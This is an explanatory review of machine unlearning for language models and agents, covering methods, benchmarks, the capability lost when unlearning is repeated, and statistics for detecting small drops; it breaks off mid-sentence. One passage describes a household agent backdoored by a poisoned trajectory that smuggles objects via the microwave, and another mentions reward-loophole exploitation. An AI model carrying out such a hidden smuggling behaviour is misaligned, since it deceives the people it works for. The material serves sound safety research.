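# Repeated unlearning in language model agents: safety gains and lost task performance

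## Unlearning, agents and the cost of a safety intervention

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. Retraining one without the unwanted material would give the cleanest result, but is usually too expensive. Developers instead make a comparatively short further adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. This adjustment usually affects other abilities too. For example, a model that has lost the details of how to rebuild a dangerous virus may also have become worse at harmless biology.

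The capability cost of a safety intervention is the ability a model loses because of it, compared with the same model without it. The safety gain is the reduction in unwanted knowledge or behaviour, as measured by a stated test. The loss is harder to judge when the model works as an agent, pursuing a goal in several steps with tools, memory or an environment. It is harder still when developers apply unlearning to the same model in more than one round, where a round is a single application. Researchers have mostly studied these two complications separately. They tend to test repeated rounds on models that answer questions, and to stop after one round when they study agents.

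### What unlearning is for

Developers use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge and unsafe behaviour for safety, and to remove private data and copyrighted text for mostly legal reasons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers can bypass a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but they cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists unsafe behaviours such as exploiting loopholes in a training reward and misusing what a model knows about its own situation. On the legal side, *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have personal data erased, and the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

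Many safety-relevant experiments remove private or copyrighted material as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because this gives researchers more control. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors to stand in for private people mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Nobody had written about these authors before, so the researchers knew exactly where the model had learned about them. Barez and colleagues regard removing specific, identifiable data as the most workable use of unlearning. They consider controlling a capability harder, since a model may rebuild a hazardous skill from harmless knowledge it has kept. Much hazardous knowledge also has good uses. Virology overlaps far more with what a biologist needs than facts about invented authors do, so the performance a model loses by forgetting twenty such authors is a poor guide to what it would lose by forgetting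 virology.

### Forget set, retain set and the combined loss

An unlearning method usually starts with a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples on which the model should behave as before. When the target is training data, the model should ideally end up behaving like one trained only on the retain set. Researchers sometimes train such a model at small scale for comparison.

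Training works by lowering a number called the loss, step by step. Most unlearning methods lower a sum of two losses, which Ren and colleagues write as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model loses the target, and the retain loss rises as the model drifts on everything else. The retain weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss; at $\lambda = 0$, nothing in the formula protects other abilities. For the retain loss, researchers commonly use either the ordinary prediction error on the retain set or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the original. Both choices directly protect only the abilities sampled in the retain set. Other abilities can survive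 only by chance or because they are related to the sampled ones.

### Four methods

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the right answer likelier. Gradient ascent flips the sign and lowers

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

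The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a hundred to one in a thousand lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the loss by the same amount, although the model had, for practical purposes, already forgotten the answer. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after that point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs on the invented authors, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish.

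Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse one, the answer in the forget set, and compares the current model with the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

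The ratio cannot be negative, so this loss cannot fall below zero. Each example pushes on the weights in the same direction as under gradient ascent, with a strength multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models agree and $W$ equals 1. As the answer becomes unlikely, $W$ shrinks towards zero and the pushing stops. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common value, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely still gets two thirds of the full push, while an answer of twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) that have each become ten times less likely gets about 2%. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

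Zhang and colleagues proved how much this helps in a simple case, a logistic classifier whose forget examples have little in common. The distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The model still diverges under NPO, however. When Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, ran NPO without a retain loss on news articles and on the Harry Potter books, the model's score on the retain set fell to zero in both cases, as it did under gradient ascent. Much of the protection that people credit to NPO comes from the retain loss used with it.

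Task-vector subtraction does without a forget loss. The developer first trains a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy has learned it to excess, giving weights $\theta_{+}$. The difference between these and the original weights $\theta_0$ points towards more of the unwanted material, and the developer steps the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{+} - \theta_0).$$

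The factor $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that subtraction cut the share of toxic text from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, from 4.8% to 0.8%, with hardly any change in how well the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity in the larger Llama-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge, because the toxic direction shared components with directions for other skills. The later paper also used a harder control task, since reasoning is more demanding than predicting Wikipedia text.

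The remaining method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li and colleagues choose one layer and write $M_\theta(t)$ for its activations at token $t$ and $M_0(t)$ for those of the original model. Averaging over the tokens of each text, they use

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\rVert^2 \ \text{(hazardous text)}, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \big\rVert^2 \ \text{(harmless text)}.$$

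The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ is a scaling factor. After training, the layer produces a large, meaningless signal on hazardous text, which is hard for later layers to process. On harmless text, it should produce the same output as before. Neither loss term can fall below zero, so training can't keep lowering the loss indefinitely, as it can with gradient ascent. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers. Ren and colleagues class the method as suppression rather than removal, since traces of the knowledge may remain in the model and may be recoverable.

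### What an agent adds

A question-answering model reads a prompt and writes a reply, while an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step $t$, the agent has a history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ of observations and actions, and draws its next action $a_t$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and the task success rate is the share of attempted tasks that the agent completes. Every action changes what the agent observes next, so an early mistake changes the conditions for every later step.

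Unlearning is a broader problem for agents with tools and memory, because the target information is no longer only in the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person's old address that is copied from a record into a profile summary and then into a stored response. Deleting the record leaves the stored copy in place, and changing the weights would not remove it either.

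Unlearning can also target something the agent does. Shi and Wang imagine a household agent that has learned, from a poisoned example, to put an alarm clock on a desk and to run a microwave along the way to smuggle out an object hidden inside. The task succeeds, so training rewards the whole sequence, and the agent may later run the microwave during an unrelated errand. No single action is harmful, and an agent that could never run a microwave would be useless for heating food, so they treat the whole trajectory as the target. Knowledge unlearning aims to make the model fail questions about the forget set, but after trajectory unlearning the agent should still put the clock on the desk some other way, so failure on the target task also counts as lost performance.

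### The test sets

TOFU contains 200 profiles of invented authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Researchers train a model on all the profiles and then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. "Forget quality" is based on a statistical comparison with a model never trained on those authors, and "model utility" combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

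MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria cover word-for-word recall, knowledge of the content, traces that reveal which texts were in the training data, performance on the retain set, large forget sets, and successive unlearning requests. According to Xu and colleagues, RWKU targets real entities and mainly evaluates whether the model keeps related facts that it should still know.

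WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous information without revealing that information, so a low score is a proxy for safety. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, including college biology and computer science, and researchers use it to measure general knowledge after unlearning. Both tests offer four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

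ALFWorld and WebShop are benchmarks for language model agents. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes ALFWorld as 3,827 simulated household tasks of six types, such as cleaning or heating an object, and allows an agent up to 50 turns on each. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, where the same paper allows 15 turns. WebShop results usually include a graded task score as well as a success rate.

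### The trade-off curve

Each value of the retain weight $\lambda$ produces a different unlearned model, with its own safety gain and capability loss. Plotting these pairs for many values of $\lambda$ gives the method's trade-off curve. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the ideal path for TOFU as running from the original model towards one trained only on the retain set.

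Better forgetting does not always mean lower utility. Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight in NPO from 0 to 5 while removing 10% of the authors in TOFU. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2 and then fell. They suspect that the retain loss helps the model keep the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the facts. Testing NPO only at a low weight would therefore have shown a loss of utility that a weight near 2 avoids without weakening forgetting.

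Comparisons between methods mislead when each method contributes a single point, as the news results of Lee and colleagues illustrate. Their scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, out of 100.

| Model | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the forget set | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
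| Gradient ascent with retain prediction loss | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain KL loss | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO with retain KL loss | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 66.2 | 55.8 |

Task-vector subtraction did not reduce task performance, because it removed nothing. Gradient ascent reduced performance far less with the KL loss than with the prediction loss, but it also forgot much less, so comparing the two results does not show which retain loss is better. The two methods with the KL loss forgot about equally and had nearly the same drop in performance, with NPO 0.6 points ahead. The model that never saw the forget set still scores 33.1 on questions about it. A score of zero is therefore a sign of over-unlearning, which means changing the model more than removing the target requires and damaging other abilities.

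A fair comparison of unlearning methods measures how much task performance each one loses at the same level of forgetting. This matching is unnecessary only when one method produces more forgetting with less loss, as RMU did in Li and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-7B. RMU lowered accuracy on the biological questions of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. SCRUB, an older method, lowered accuracy on the biological questions only to 43.8% and MMLU by nearly seven points. Results are seldom so clear-cut, and matching matters more with repeated rounds, because a method that produces slightly less forgetting each time will seem to preserve task performance better.

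### Why developers repeat it

Deletion requests arrive at different times. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Alice asks for her data to be removed under the GDPR, and Bob asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to complete each request, so it must finish Alice's before Bob's arrives, and then process Bob's on a model that unlearning has already altered.

Hazards also emerge piecemeal. Li and colleagues removed biological and cyber knowledge together, alternating between the two in a single run, but left chemistry alone because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of ability. A developer who later decided that removing chemistry was worth the loss would need another round of unlearning. Behaviour may also need later correction, because testers may find a poisoned trajectory only after the agent is in use, and a once acceptable procedure may become obsolete. Some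 rounds may use other safety techniques, and Barez and colleagues warn that combining different techniques can compound the loss of performance.

A developer could avoid repeated rounds of unlearning by collecting removal requests and then applying them all at once to the original model. Legal deadlines limit how long requests can wait, and urgent hazards limit it further. A single large removal also lowers performance. Lee and colleagues found that performance on the retain set fell as the forget set grew, much as it did when requests were handled one after another.

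## What a small drop in a score can hide

When Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with RMU, the model's MMLU score fell by one point. A drop of that size may mean that the model has become very slightly worse at everything, which few users would notice, or that it has lost most of what it knew about one or two subjects. The damage also depends on how many steps an agent's tasks take and, if the developer unlearns repeatedly, on how many rounds follow. On a small test set, chance alone can produce or mask a drop of a few points.

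### Averages

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if accuracy in one subject falls by 40 points and the rest stay the same, the unweighted mean falls by 40/57, or 0.7 points. A fall from 65% to 25% would reduce the model to guessing in that subject. A model could therefore lose everything the test measures about virology while its overall score fell from 58.1% to 57.4%. More generally, a loss of $d$ points on a share $w$ of the questions lowers the average by $wd$. A one-point drop in the MMLU mean could come from a drop of one point in every subject or of 28.5 points in each of two subjects.

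Unlearning probably harms performance in some subjects more than others. Ren and colleagues describe how forgetting spreads from the target to similar material, so most of the damage should fall on subjects close to the forget set. They also note that unlearning benchmarks often come with their own utility criteria, whereas developers test a model on internal suites before release. They consider unlearning acceptable only if performance on those internal tests stays stable. However, a developer who looks only at the average score on an internal suite could still miss a large loss in one subject.

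Agent benchmarks average over different kinds of task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated web services. Agents passed 74.4% of runs on the longest chains, excluding two environments that no model ever solved. Among the nine remaining environments, they passed only 4% of runs in one and 18% in another, which implies an average of about 92% across the other seven. If unlearning ruined performance in one of those seven, the overall average would fall by about ten points. In a benchmark with 50 environments, the same loss would lower the average by less than two points.

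Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can also hide a loss. Suppose an agent's chance of completing a task falls from 85% to 75%, and attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts hardly changes, from 99.99% to 99.9%, but its chance of succeeding all five times falls from 44% to 24%. Wan and colleagues found a similar contrast between models. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in five runs varied only from 85% to 92%, while the share it solved every time varied from 42% to 86%. Succeeding every time matters more when an agent sends payments or deletes files, because it can't just try again.

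### Steps

Errors compound when an agent has to get every step right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and any mistake ruins the task, the agent completes a task of $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Over 50 steps, a fall in $p$ from 99% to 98% cuts the completion rate from about 61% to 36%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to $s$:

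$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% step accuracy has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 98% has an even chance of completing about 34. When errors are rare, doubling the error rate roughly halves the length of task that an agent can manage. The same one-point loss matters much less when accuracy is already low. A fall from 80% to 79% shortens the length an agent has an even chance of completing only from 3.1 steps to 2.9. Unlearning that lowers step accuracy by one point therefore shortens manageable tasks most for the agents that were most reliable beforehand.

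The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first two. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

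To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but they did worse as the share of errors rose. For such models, $p^t$ understates the harm of a small loss in accuracy per step, because each error makes later ones more likely. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents reason in this way, so the constant-accuracy formula may fit them better than it fit the models that failed early.

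Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Ord abandoned the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that the risk declined during a task for every model. A declining risk would make long tasks less fragile than $p^t$ implies.

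Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of success against task length cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%. By step 30, most of the attempts still running are on the easier tasks, so the overall failure rate per step has fallen even though the risk within each task has not changed. Zhao then tested within-task risk directly in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. Step accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore overestimate step accuracy on long ones, even before any error has occurred.

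The assumption that jobs succeed or fail independently is also wrong, but agents do better than it predicts. Wan and colleagues measured how often models passed each job alone and multiplied the rates to predict success on 20-job chains. They predicted 41.4% success but observed 74.4%. Part of the gap arose because the grading did not check every intermediate job in a chain. The researchers also suggest that failures cluster, since a model that handles the early jobs in an environment tends to handle the later ones.

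The effect of a one-point drop in average step accuracy depends on how the added errors are spread across tasks. If unlearning raises the error rate from 1% to 2% on every 50-step task, completion falls from 61% to 36%. If it instead raises the error rate from 1% to 11% on a tenth of the tasks and leaves the others unchanged, the average drop is the same, but overall completion falls only to 54%, and the agent completes just 0.3% of the affected tasks. A developer can't tell these cases apart from average step accuracy, and so has to run whole tasks and report success by type of task.

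### Errors that agents correct

Mistakes compound less when an agent notices and fixes them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded agent runs. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in tasks on desktop and browser applications, and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Recoveries typically took two or three steps. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. Smaller models can do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later fixed only 18.7% of its erroneous steps in multi-turn tool use.

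If an agent corrects a share $r$ of its errors, the risk of a fatal error at each step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. With the measured shares, this simple model gives the following completion rates for a 50-step task.

| Share of errors corrected | Completion with 1% errors per step | Completion with 2% errors per step | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 |
| 18.7% | 66.5% | 44.1% | 22.4 |
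| 32.8% | 71.4% | 50.8% | 20.5 |
| 54.8% | 79.7% | 63.5% | 16.2 |

Correcting errors reduces the loss by at most a third, and only if the agent can still correct them as well after unlearning. Suppose the error rate doubles and the share of errors corrected falls from 54.8% to 32.8%. Completion then drops from 79.7% to 50.8%, a loss of 29 points, which is more than an agent that never corrected errors would lose. Ordinary question-answering tests would not detect the decline in error correction, because they don't let a model recover from a mistake.

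The benefit of partial correction is also doubtful. In the runs with errors that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely, so the gap does not measure the effect of recovery alone. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that having evidence of an error available is often not enough for agents to correct it.

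### Rounds

Losses multiply over rounds much as they do over steps. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that loses 3% of its utility per round. After 20 rounds it could lose "up to 45%", since about 54% would remain ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$). This figure is calculated rather than measured, although they add that the loss per round is often much greater than 3%.

A "3% drop" can mean 3% of the current score or 3 points, and the two give very different results over repeated rounds. A model that starts at 60 and loses 3% of its current score in each round ends at 32.6 after 20 rounds, while one that loses 3 points in each round ends at zero. A report that doesn't specify which it means is of little use for predicting scores over a sequence of rounds.

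The example also assumes an equal relative loss each time. Losses might instead shrink, perhaps because the first round has already made changes that later rounds would otherwise make, or they might grow. Accumulative decline is the sum of the losses from each round, while cascading degradation is extra loss that occurs because earlier rounds have already partly erased what a later round targets. A 3% loss in the first round could be followed by equal, shrinking or growing losses.

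| Loss in successive rounds | Utility left after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 3%, then half the previous loss each time | 94% |
| 3% every time | 54% |
| 3%, then a tenth more than the previous loss each time | 16% |

An experiment with one round cannot tell them apart, and only experiments that run the sequence can show which pattern a method follows.

An agent's small losses in step accuracy add up over rounds of unlearning and compound over the steps of a task. Suppose each round lowers step accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 99%. After one round, the completion rate for 50-step tasks falls from 60.5% to 57.5%. After 20 rounds, step accuracy is 97% and the completion rate is 22%. A test of single steps would show a drop of only 0.1 points in each round and two points over all 20.

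### Sampling error

No ordinary benchmark could detect a change of a tenth of a point, and many agent benchmarks would miss much larger ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that someone might have asked. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the standard error, which describes the typical size of the sampling error, is

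$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 tasks and 85% success, the standard error of the success rate is 2.5 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either way. If success falls from 85% to 82% after unlearning, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to a 4-point gain. A researcher could truthfully report "no significant drop", but would probably report the same if the real loss were 5 points. Detecting a true 3-point loss four times out of five would take about 2,400 tasks for each model.

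*evalci* (2026) warns that even on a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often within the noise. The standard error formula also assumes that questions are independent. Miller shows that the true standard error can be three times as large when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage. If a model tends to remember or forget each of TOFU's invented authors as a whole, 400 questions about 20 authors carry far less information than 400 unrelated questions.

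Running the original and the unlearned model on the same tasks helps, because the researcher can then compare them task by task. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the original completes and $c$ the share that only the unlearned model completes. The drop is $b - c$, with standard error

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In a task-by-task comparison, tasks on which the models agree add no noise. For the same fall from 85% to 82% on 200 tasks, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 6 points if the unlearned model loses eight tasks and gains two. If it loses 26 and gains 20, the interval is about as wide as for independent runs.

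Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, which creates many such gains and losses by chance. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and invented but plausible variances, the smallest reliably detectable difference falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. More repeats can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

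### Answers that change

If a model fails 26 tasks it used to pass and passes 20 it used to fail, its score drops by only six tasks, even though 46 outcomes changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues studied this problem in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which looked at compressed models, mainly quantized ones, which store their weights with fewer bits. They counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

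Dutta and colleagues found that the gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and one right one, so random damage might be expected to spoil more answers than it repairs. They cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers. The researchers measured the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and the next most probable. This gap was smaller for wrong answers, so a slight disturbance was more likely to change them. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, for example, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, against 13.2% of the wrong ones. A fair share of the changed wrong answers became correct.

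Such gains do not make up for the losses if the model got the newly correct answers by luck. Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade written answers in two-turn conversations, where the model had no options to guess from. Models with many flips did markedly worse on this task than the originals, despite similar accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. An agent's work is more like the written task, because an agent produces long outputs and builds on them.

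*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces measures related to flips back to 2016, when researchers studied "churn", the disagreement between a model and its retrained version. Compression is an imperfect analogy for unlearning because it disturbs the whole model without targeting any topic, whereas unlearning pushes the model away from particular answers. Gains and losses are therefore less likely to cancel out in unlearning. Unlearning is also meant to change answers on the forget set, so flips help measure lost capability only on material the model should retain.

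Some answers flip for reasons unrelated to unlearning. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that measured how many answers changed when researchers only switched software, restarted the model or grouped the questions differently, and counted only flips beyond that number as an effect of quantization. For unlearning, a matched control is also useful, meaning a model given the same extra training without the unlearning signal. If the control flips 8% of retained answers and the unlearned model flips 9%, most of the changes come from extra training in general.

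### How small is small enough

A small drop in a score sometimes does reflect a small loss in performance, but showing this requires a non-inferiority test. The usual significance test assumes no difference and looks for evidence against it, so the easiest way to get "no significant drop" is to run a small, noisy experiment. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the researcher sets a margin in advance, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and concludes that the model is good enough only if the confidence bound on the loss lies within that margin.

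This standard is hard for agent benchmarks to meet. If two models each score 85% in independent runs of 200 tasks, a loss of up to 5.9 points is still possible at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, so the result can't rule out a 3-point loss. If the models are truly equally good, a researcher needs about 1,750 tasks per model for an 80% chance of ruling it out. Comparing the models task by task on the same tasks cuts this to about 340 if only 5% of tasks change outcome.

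*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applied such a test to compressed coding models, with a 3-point margin and 542 tasks. The adjusted p-value was below 0.001 for the model with 3 billion parameters and 0.051 for those with 1.5 and 7 billion. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the study established non-inferiority for the 3-billion model and narrowly missed it for the other two. These near misses leave open whether compression harmed those two models.

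The opposite mistake is to treat every detectable drop as important. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, paired tests detected a difference between the languages for four of twelve models. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin the researchers had chosen to match the width of their difficulty levels. A developer can likewise reasonably accept a small drop if the loss is spread evenly, the tasks are short and no further rounds of unlearning will follow.

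A 10-point margin on step accuracy would be useless for an agent with long tasks. If a developer will tolerate a fall in the completion rate for 50-step tasks from 60.5% to 55.5%, step accuracy can fall by only 0.17 points under the simple formula. Repeated unlearning also requires comparing each round with the original model. A developer who instead allows each round to lose up to 3 points relative to the previous one could approve all 20 rounds and end up with a model nearly 60 points worse.

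## Experiments that repeat unlearning on one model

In 2024, researchers began to test whether the utility lost per round shrinks, stays constant or grows. In a typical experiment, they divide the unwanted material into portions, remove them from a trained model one after another, and measure utility after each removal. The experiments below mostly use methods designed for a single round. Utility usually fell over the sequence, and the loss per round grew in the series with the most detailed results.

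### The first sequences

For MUSE, Lee and colleagues collected 3.3 million tokens of BBC news and split them into four portions of about 0.8 million. They removed the portions one after another from LLaMA-2 7B, using gradient ascent and NPO with and without a retain loss. Performance on the retain set tended to drop significantly as the number of requests grew. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran four rounds of unlearning on MUSE's news articles, also with a Llama 2 model. Utility fell to zero in the third or fourth round with both gradient ascent and NPO, even with a retain loss.

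Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, removed biology, physics, chemistry and then economics from LLaMA2-7B, with one request for each subject. They measured lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and OpenbookQA, which asks about simple facts such as what poison can harm. Two of the ordinary methods train the model to give randomly chosen answers to the questions it should forget. By the fourth request, the model had lost 20% of accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA under these methods. The larger loss on OpenbookQA, whose questions are closer to school science, is consistent with damage spreading mainly to related material. Under two other methods, accuracy dropped sharply after the first request.

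The same researchers also removed 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU's invented authors in three successive requests. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, accuracy on the remaining authors fell from 85.8% to 81.9%, then 70.4%, then 19.0%, and accuracy on real authors ended at zero. Each request was larger than the one before, so this series can't separate the effect of repetition from that of size.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, kept the requests equal in size. They removed 1% of TOFU's authors, or two authors, per round from a Llama 2 chat model for ten rounds, then ran similar sequences with 5% for ten rounds and 10% for nine. In the 1% sequence, every existing method drove utility to nearly zero at some point, except one that trained the model to answer "I don't know". NPO kept acceptable utility when it removed 5% or 10% of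 the authors at once, but its utility reached zero within a few rounds of 1%, even though it had removed fewer authors in total.

These 2024 studies used 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023, so their figures don't predict what a current model would lose. Newer papers that rerun the ordinary methods for comparison still report large losses. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the three TOFU sequences. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately in all three. NPO and the "I don't know" method started reasonably well in the 5% and 10% sequences but got much worse over the rounds. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer, gave steadier results.

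That steadiness is misleading because the curve averages a utility score and a forgetting score. When Zare Zade and colleagues removed 10% of the authors in a single round, DPO scored 0 for utility and 74 for forgetting, an average of 37. Its steady average of about 45 in the 10% sequence could therefore come from a model that lost nearly all its utility in the first round and had little left to lose in later rounds.

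*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the longest sequence for an ordinary unlearning method, applying gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B for 100 requests. A single removal had little effect, but after 25 requests accuracy had fallen rapidly on both the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent is the ordinary method most prone to collapse, so others might withstand more requests. The paper also tests a method designed for long sequences, using up to 300 requests and models with up to 14 billion parameters.

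### NPO on TOFU, round by round

Wuerkaixi and colleagues report results for every round of a TOFU sequence in which they removed four authors in each of five rounds from Phi-1.5, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows their results for NPO combined with ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The fourth column shows what utility would have been if every round had reduced it by the same share as the first. The last column gives the word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answers and the true answers about the authors removed in that round. Before unlearning, this overlap was at least 0.96 for each group of authors.

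| Round | Utility | Share lost in this round | Utility predicted from round 1 | Overlap on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.524 | – | 0.524 | – |
| 1 | 0.482 | 7.9% | 0.482 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 7.3% | 0.444 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 14.7% | 0.409 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 19.1% | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 40.4% | 0.347 | 0.323 |

The prediction for the last round is

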